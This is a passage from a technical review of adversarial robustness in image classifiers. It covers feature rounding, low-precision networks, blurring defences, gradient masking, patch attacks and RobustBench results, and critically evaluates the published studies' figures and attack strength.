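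The penalty seems to help with this second problem by keeping features within range. Lin and colleagues compared 4-bit networks that clip features at 1 with ones that clip at 6. Rescaling the neighbouring layers makes the two designs equivalent. Without the penalty, clean accuracy was 93.49% when clipping at 1 and 94.41% when clipping at 6. With the penalty, it was 95.14% and 95.09%.

### How much the rounding contributes

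Lin and colleagues first tested WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack at δ = 8. The table gives accuracy under attack for different penalty strengths and numbers of bits. The last column is the average accuracy of the five quantised networks.

| λ | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 16.2% |
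| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% | 40.7% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 50.9% |

Without the penalty, rounding to 4 bits cuts accuracy from 39.3% to 19.0%. With the strongest penalty in the table, the best quantised network reaches 51.8%, 12.5 points above the ordinary full-precision network. The penalty alone accounts for 9.8 of those points, since the penalised network reaches 49.1% without rounding.

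The remaining 2.7 points are the gain of the best of five quantised networks, and picking the best tends to exaggerate the benefit. On average, rounding lowers accuracy by 1.1 points at λ = 0.0003, leaves it unchanged at 0.0006 and raises it by 1.8 points at 0.001. At the two weaker settings, most of the quantised networks are no more robust than the full-precision ones, although Lin and colleagues write that quantised networks are consistently more robust. The trend does support their reasoning, because rounding stops lowering accuracy as the penalty grows.

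For 4-bit networks, accuracy under attack peaked at about λ = 0.002 and then declined slowly. Lin and colleagues used that value with one-bit features in the rest of their experiments, which included PGD attacks. These are their CIFAR-10 results at δ = 8. "DQ" means the penalty combined with one-bit rounding, and the black-box images come from a separately trained VGG-16.

| Training | Clean | One-step | PGD | Black-box PGD |
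|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary + DQ | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| One-step adversarial, random start | 91.6% | 52% | 43% | 91% |
| One-step adversarial, random start + DQ | 94.0% | 63% | 50% | 92% |
| PGD adversarial | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| PGD adversarial + DQ | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% |

With ordinary training, accuracy is 53% under the one-step attack but falls to 4% under PGD, so the one-step result is weak evidence of robustness. Another of their experiments also shows that one-step attacks can be misleading. A network trained on one-step attacks without a random start had 94.18% accuracy under that attack, but only 51.65% on attacked images generated using a different network.

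Adding DQ to PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50% and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adding it to one-step adversarial training with a random start raised accuracy at δ = 8 from 30% to 47%. The penalty is a more likely source of these large gains than the rounding, because rounding brought no gain when Lin and colleagues separately tested 2-bit ReLU6 features with PGD training and no penalty. However, they did not test adversarial training with the penalty but without rounding.

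### How strong the attacks were

Their PGD took ten steps of 1/255 at δ = 8 and only two steps at δ = 2. They say it has the same random start as their one-step attack, with each colour value moved up or down by half the limit. At δ = 8, a value that starts 4 steps in the wrong direction can end at most 6 steps in the right one, so the attack cannot reach the full limit of 8 on about half the values.

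A current evaluation would add AutoAttack with BPDA, several restarts, and adversarial images transferred from the same network without its quantisers. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 45.8% they measured with twenty steps of PGD. A drop of that size would leave much of a six-point gain intact if it affected both networks equally, but the MeanSparse results show that the drop may be unequal.

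The baseline is also weaker than it could be. Lin and colleagues drew the strength ε of each training attack from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, so about half of the attacks had ε below 5.4. Training at a higher ε might by itself produce part of the improvement at δ = 8.

Lin and colleagues say that their method consistently improves black-box robustness, but their results are mixed. Without adversarial training, the method lowers accuracy under black-box PGD from 64% to 50%. With adversarial training, it raises black-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1 point after one-step training and by 3 points after PGD training. White-box PGD remains much stronger than black-box PGD throughout, so there is no sign of severe gradient masking.

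### Smoothing early features

An operator can also use a feature's position in the image, which rounding does not. *BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) blurs the feature maps after the first layer to stop an attack that puts black and white stickers on stop signs. It replaces each feature with a weighted average of its neighbours in the same channel. A sticker can change its small area of the image by any amount, producing a spike in the first layer's features that neighbouring features do not share.

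They tested a network with three convolutions on 40 images of stop signs, using stickers computed for the network without a blur:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 3×3 blur of the image | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5×5 blur of the image | 100% | 67.5% |
| 3×3 blur of first-layer features | 100% | 65% |
| 5×5 blur of first-layer features | 87.5% | 17.5% |

Blurring features works better than blurring the image, but the reason may have little to do with the first layer's sensitivity. A blur and a convolution are both weighted sums, so if the filter moves one pixel at a time, applying them in either order gives the same result away from the image's edges. The advantage must therefore come from something else, such as an activation function between the convolution and the blur, or a first-layer filter that moves several pixels at a time, which would make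 a 5×5 blur of the features cover more of the image.

Raju and Lipasti then replaced the fixed blur with training penalties that encourage smooth first-layer features, and attacked the trained networks with full access to them. The penalty that initially worked best cut the attack's success from 90% to 10% for the most vulnerable target class. When they added the same penalty to the attacker's objective, so that the attack also favoured smooth features, success rose to 47.5%. A different penalty, on the total variation of the features, held success to 20% under the adaptive attack, but clean accuracy on the full test set fell from 91% to 85.6%.

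None of this works against small changes across the whole image. PGD at δ = 8 succeeded on every image against every version of the defence. Raju and Lipasti expected this, because their method assumes that the disturbance is confined to one area. An attacker who may change every pixel can also choose a disturbance that varies slowly across the image, so that it passes through a blur.

Raju and Lipasti also act early for a different reason from Sridhar and colleagues. After the first layer, a sticker's effect is still in one place, while features in later layers combine information from wider areas. Blurring later layers reduced clean accuracy, and Raju and Lipasti found that those layers' feature maps naturally contain more fine detail. This supports smoothing early, but the scaled floor treats each feature separately, without using its neighbours.

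### The RobustBench record

Besides AutoAttack results, RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outside contributors and lists each model's "best known robust accuracy". In April 2026, the highest such accuracy on CIFAR-10 at δ = 8 was 73.71%, for the WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse to this network, and that version was second, at 73.10%.

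In July 2026, Bunzel still names the MeanSparse version as the most robust, because *VanillaBench* ranks models by AutoAttack alone. The collection has 98 models, as many as the April leaderboard, and none dates from after 2024, so the record appears to have stood for about two years.

MeanSparse is the only method among the ten highest entries on RobustBench that rounds or flattens features. The largest improvements have come from more training data, larger networks and better training methods. The record network used 300 million synthetic images. Sridhar and colleagues used the WideResNet-28-10 design, and the best network of that design reaches 67.73% robust accuracy with 20 million synthetic images and a different training loss. That is about 17 points above the 50.80% that Gowal and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training.

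Redesigning the network has brought smaller gains. RaWideResNet-70-16, which was designed for robustness, reaches 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for a standard WideResNet-70-16 also trained on 50 million synthetic images.

Changes after training can still improve clean accuracy. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one without further training. It has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the standard WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-100 it gains more clean accuracy and loses slightly less robust accuracy. RobustBench lists it at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading network.

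## What running the whole network at low precision does

Rounding throughout a network is routine engineering, unlike rounding after one block, which is a research idea. Phones, cameras and microcontrollers often store a network's weights and features as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which need less memory and energy than the usual 32-bit numbers. The evidence suggests that this rounding gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. Without adversarial training, networks at 8 or 4 bits lose nearly all their accuracy to a well-chosen attack at δ = 8, and most reports of extra robustness rely on attacks that don't work properly on rounded networks.

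### What to round, and when

Rounding the weights changes a network once, before it processes any images. The rounded weights produce slightly different features, but these still vary continuously with the image, so gradients pass through and PGD works. Rounding the features, however, blocks the gradient at every layer.

Post-training quantisation rounds a finished network. It runs a small set of images through the network to find the range of each layer's features, then spreads the quantisation levels over that range. Quantisation-aware training keeps the rounding in place during training and uses the straight-through estimator, so the weights can adapt to the rounding. The quantiser that Sridhar and colleagues added is a kind of post-training quantisation, limited to the features at one point in the network.

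Eight-bit rounding is also much finer than theirs. If features run from 0 to 6, 8 bits give levels about 0.024 apart, a fifth of the step at β = 8. With 4 bits the step is 0.4, and with 2 bits it is 2. An 8-bit network computes almost the same function as the original, so a large gain in robustness from 8-bit rounding is suspicious.

### Rounding weights compared with rounding features

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at full precision and at 1 to 4 bits. In the low-bit networks, they rounded either the weights alone or both the weights and the output of each block. They used no adversarial training, and they left the input layer and the last layer unrounded so that the networks would train well.

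They ran five attacks on each network. The one-step attack and BIM, which is essentially PGD without a random start, follow the gradient within a limit of about 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows the gradient, but it has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change, by L2 norm, that alters the answer. SPSA and ZOO estimate the gradient from the network's outputs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

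| Attack | Full precision | Weights and features, 1 bit | Weights and features, 2 bits | Weights and features, 4 bits | Weights only, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| One-step | 12% | 66% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% | 0% |

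Rounding only the weights gave no apparent robustness. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded the features too, ZOO almost stopped working, but the Carlini–Wagner attack and SPSA still broke the 2-bit and 4-bit networks. This is gradient masking, and it affected ZOO even though ZOO does not need access to the network's gradients.

ZOO nudges one colour value up and down by a tiny amount, and divides the difference in output by the distance between the two nudged values. Suppose the two nudges move a feature by 0.0002 in total, and a 4-bit quantiser has levels 1/15 apart. The rounded feature stays the same 99.7% of the time. Otherwise it jumps by 0.067, which is 333 times the true change. The estimates are right on average, but any single estimate is useless. SPSA changes all the colour values together, which works better when the output changes in jumps. The Carlini–Wagner attack used the straight-through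 estimator, so it attacked the network much as BPDA would.

The 1-bit network shows the same problem with a gradient-based attack. It kept 66% accuracy under BIM but only 16% under SPSA with the same limit. Some of that 16% may be real robustness, but the network also lost 10 points of clean accuracy.

Bernhard and colleagues saw another sign of masking in the size of ZOO's successful changes, which had an average L2 norm of 0.13 at 2 bits, compared with 0.72 at full precision. A simpler explanation is that ZOO fooled the 2-bit network on only about 4% of images, presumably ones already close to another class. At 4 bits, where ZOO fooled more images, the average was 1.09.

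Bernhard and colleagues also found that adversarial images made for one precision often failed at another, and proposed using this as a defence. Their system runs five networks of different precision and answers only if enough of them agree. On CIFAR-10, it answered for 87% of clean images. When the attacker used the Carlini–Wagner attack on the full-precision network, the system rejected or correctly classified 60% of the attacked images. They acknowledge that the defence would not stop an attacker who knows how the device's network works.

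The weak transfer may have little to do with rounding, because each network was trained separately. Training two full-precision networks and transferring adversarial images between them would have shown how much of the effect came from differences in their weights. The result therefore gives no reason to expect transfer attacks to fail against a quantiser added to an already trained network.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that low precision gives limited resistance. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 to about 0% accuracy at every precision from 1 to 16 bits, but it needed larger changes at low precision. The average L2 norm of the changes was 0.11 at full precision, 0.16 at 8 bits, 0.25 at 4 bits and 0.82 at 1 bit. Even the largest of these is less than half of 1.74, the norm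 when every colour value changes by 8/255. Poor gradients could also explain the increase, since they would lead the attack to larger changes than necessary.

Another result in the same paper suggests that rounding isn't the only cause. Under the one-step attack, accuracy was 11.9% at full precision, 13.7% at 1 bit and 36.7% at 16 bits. Rounding to 16 bits leaves 65,536 levels, so it changes almost nothing. The gain at 16 bits probably comes from some other part of the low-precision training method, which also clips features to the range from 0 to 1.

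### Eight-bit networks on small devices

Apparent robustness at 8 bits also depends heavily on the attack. In one comparison in *David and Goliath* (2024), a study of networks for small devices, an 8-bit network kept 66% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 6.5% for the 32-bit version. The figures under AutoAttack were 8.2% and 5.3%. Square Attack relies on small changes in the class scores, and 8-bit scores may be too coarse to show them. Even attacks that don't use gradients can therefore overstate robustness when the whole network is rounded.

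Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, got around the problem by attacking a copy. They assumed the attacker could feed images to an 8-bit network on a microcontroller but could see only the predicted class. They sent the network 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a full-precision ResNet-50 to give the same answers. Across their experiments, such copies agreed with the original on 82% to 84% of images. They then attacked the copy at δ = 8 and gave the resulting images to the device.

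The copying method cut accuracy by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best earlier attack, which could also see the network's confidence scores, cut it by only 19.7 points. Against full-precision networks, however, the copying method did worse than existing attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that 8-bit networks may have looked robust only because researchers used unsuitable attacks. An attacker who extracted the real weights could push accuracy below 38.0%, since the copy had a different architecture from the original network.

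### Adversarial training and rounding in different orders

Published studies disagree about whether using fewer bits helps or hurts robustness. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attribute much of the disagreement to the order of steps. They varied the starting weights, precision, and subsequent training of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at δ = 8. Weights and features have the same precision.

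| Procedure | 4 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then rounding | 87.91% / 0.02% | 91.98% / 0.00% | 92.15% / 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, then rounding | 76.16% / 47.84% | 76.95% / 46.58% | 77.06% / 46.43% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary retraining with rounding | 88.95% / 0.10% | 90.48% / 0.03% | 90.93% / 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, then adversarial retraining with rounding | 76.18% / 48.48% | 77.41% / 47.36% | 77.46% / 46.34% |
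| Adversarial training with rounding from the start | 72.17% / 45.83% | 74.41% / 46.79% | 76.30% / 46.83% |

Adversarial training accounts for nearly all the robustness in this table, and rounding a finished robust network preserves it. However, retraining a robust network on clean images to adapt it to low precision removed the robustness completely after sixty epochs. The retraining caused this loss, since accuracy under attack fell to zero even in the 32-bit column, where precision was not reduced.

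Adversarial retraining avoids this but takes much more computation. Li and colleagues also tried a less computationally demanding method, which trains the low-precision network to imitate a robust full-precision one without generating any attacks. A 6-bit network that started from robust weights reached 76.41% clean and 48.50% robust accuracy, and 76.45% and 47.93% with only 1% of the training images. When it started from random weights, it reached only 35.66% robust accuracy.

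Rounding an already trained robust network is the closest of these procedures to what Sridhar and colleagues did. Rounding the whole network to 4 bits appears to raise robust accuracy by 1.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points. The quantiser after layer3 of ResNet-18 appeared to raise robust accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.2. Li and colleagues write that robustness falls as precision is lowered in this case, but their figures show a slight increase. Either way, the change is small enough that masking could explain it, as the MeanSparse results showed.

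The comparison can't show whether an early layer is a good place to round, because Li and colleagues changed the precision of every layer together, and a gain in one layer could hide a loss in another. Their method for rounding trained networks also places more levels where values are common, whereas the scaled floor spaces its levels evenly.

Rounding had a larger effect on weak attacks. In networks without adversarial training, reducing the features to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD at δ = 1 by 33.47 points, compared with 7.31 points for reducing the weights to 2 bits. This fits Lin and colleagues' observation that rounding can remove small disturbances, but it also fits gradient masking, which affects features much more than weights. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack as a black-box check, but three of its four attacks rely on gradients.

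In a later experiment, *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) ran 20 steps of PGD at δ ≈ 8 on networks without adversarial training. Accuracy was 3.21% at full precision, 8.32% after rounding a finished network, and 52.64% after training with rounding. They argue that quantisation-aware training lets a network adapt. A failed attack is a much more likely explanation for the 52.64%, because Li and colleagues found at most 0.01% robust accuracy in networks trained with rounding from the start on clean images. The attack looks weak at full precision too, since an adversarially trained network kept 74.53% accuracy under it, which on CIFAR-10 would beat the record of 73.71%.

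### Patches that survive rounding

A patch attack, like the stickers in the *BlurNet* experiments, can change a small region of the image by any amount. On CIFAR-10, a 6×6 patch covers 36 of 1,024 pixels. Guesmi and colleagues used two methods, LAVAN and GAP, to make patches that each work on many images. They made the patches on full-precision networks and applied them to networks trained at lower precision. The table shows the attack success rate.

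| Network and patch | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, LAVAN | 86.4% | 83.2% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-56, GAP | 84.4% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| VGG-19, LAVAN | 89.0% | 85.6% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| VGG-19, GAP | 95.8% | 59.7% | 48.7% | 40.7% |

LAVAN patches transferred well even to 2-bit networks, while GAP patches lost about half their success. Two vision transformers at 8 bits also remained vulnerable. The success of LAVAN patches on ImageNet fell from 91.8% to 62.1% for one and from 93.6% to 64.8% for the other, but this test didn't separate the effect of rounding features from that of rounding weights. All these figures understate the danger, because an attacker could make the patch on the low-precision network.

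Rounding probably does so little here because patches change pixel values so much. An attack at δ = 8 moves a colour value by 0.03, but a patch can move it by as much as 1. The features under the patch then change by many quantisation steps, and rounding barely alters a change that large. Guesmi and colleagues instead emphasise that patch gradients stay more similar across precisions than those of ordinary attacks. At 2 bits, the cosine similarity to the full-precision gradient is only slightly higher for patches (0.10) than for PGD (0.08).

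Two proposed defences are based on training. QADT-R trains the network on patched images while switching it at random between 2, 4, 5, 8 and 32 bits. It makes the patches under simulated rounding and adds noise to the training gradients. TriQDef (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) also trains on patches at several precisions. It penalises feature maps or input gradients for having similar edges and textures at different precisions, so that a patch made at one precision is less likely to work at another.

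The next table gives the success of LAVAN patches on CIFAR-10. "New" patches differ from those used in training, for example in size, position or the precision at which the attacker made them.

| Training | 32 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | New, 32 bits | New, 4 bits | New, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.4% | 76.2% | 73.1% | – | – | – |
| Earlier patch training | 51.4% | 43.2% | 39.7% | 77.2% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
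| QADT-R | 28.5% | 20.5% | 19.3% | 30.1% | 22.3% | 21.0% |
| TriQDef | 32.4% | 28.4% | 26.2% | 35.6% | 29.1% | 27.3% |

Both defences reduce attack success by more than 50 points at 32 bits, where there is no low-precision rounding, so the protection comes mostly from the training. Going from 32 bits to 2 bits lowers success by only another 6 to 9 points. Even that drop is uncertain, because in a separate test of QADT-R's components, the success rate of attacks on the full method rose from 24.8% at 32 bits to 31.3% at 2 bits.

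TriQDef's comparison with other defences on ImageNet also has a problem, because its table of robust accuracy lists 53.4% and 37.1% for the earlier patch training, and another table lists the same numbers as attack success rates.

TriQDef applies its feature penalty only to early and middle layers. Guesmi and colleagues chose these layers because they mainly represent edges and textures, and because constraining later layers might damage the network's ability to recognise what is in the image. Removing the penalty raised attack success at 2 bits from 26.2% to 55.9%, but they didn't report moving it to later layers. The penalty is also designed to make features differ between precisions, not to stop early layers from amplifying a disturbance.
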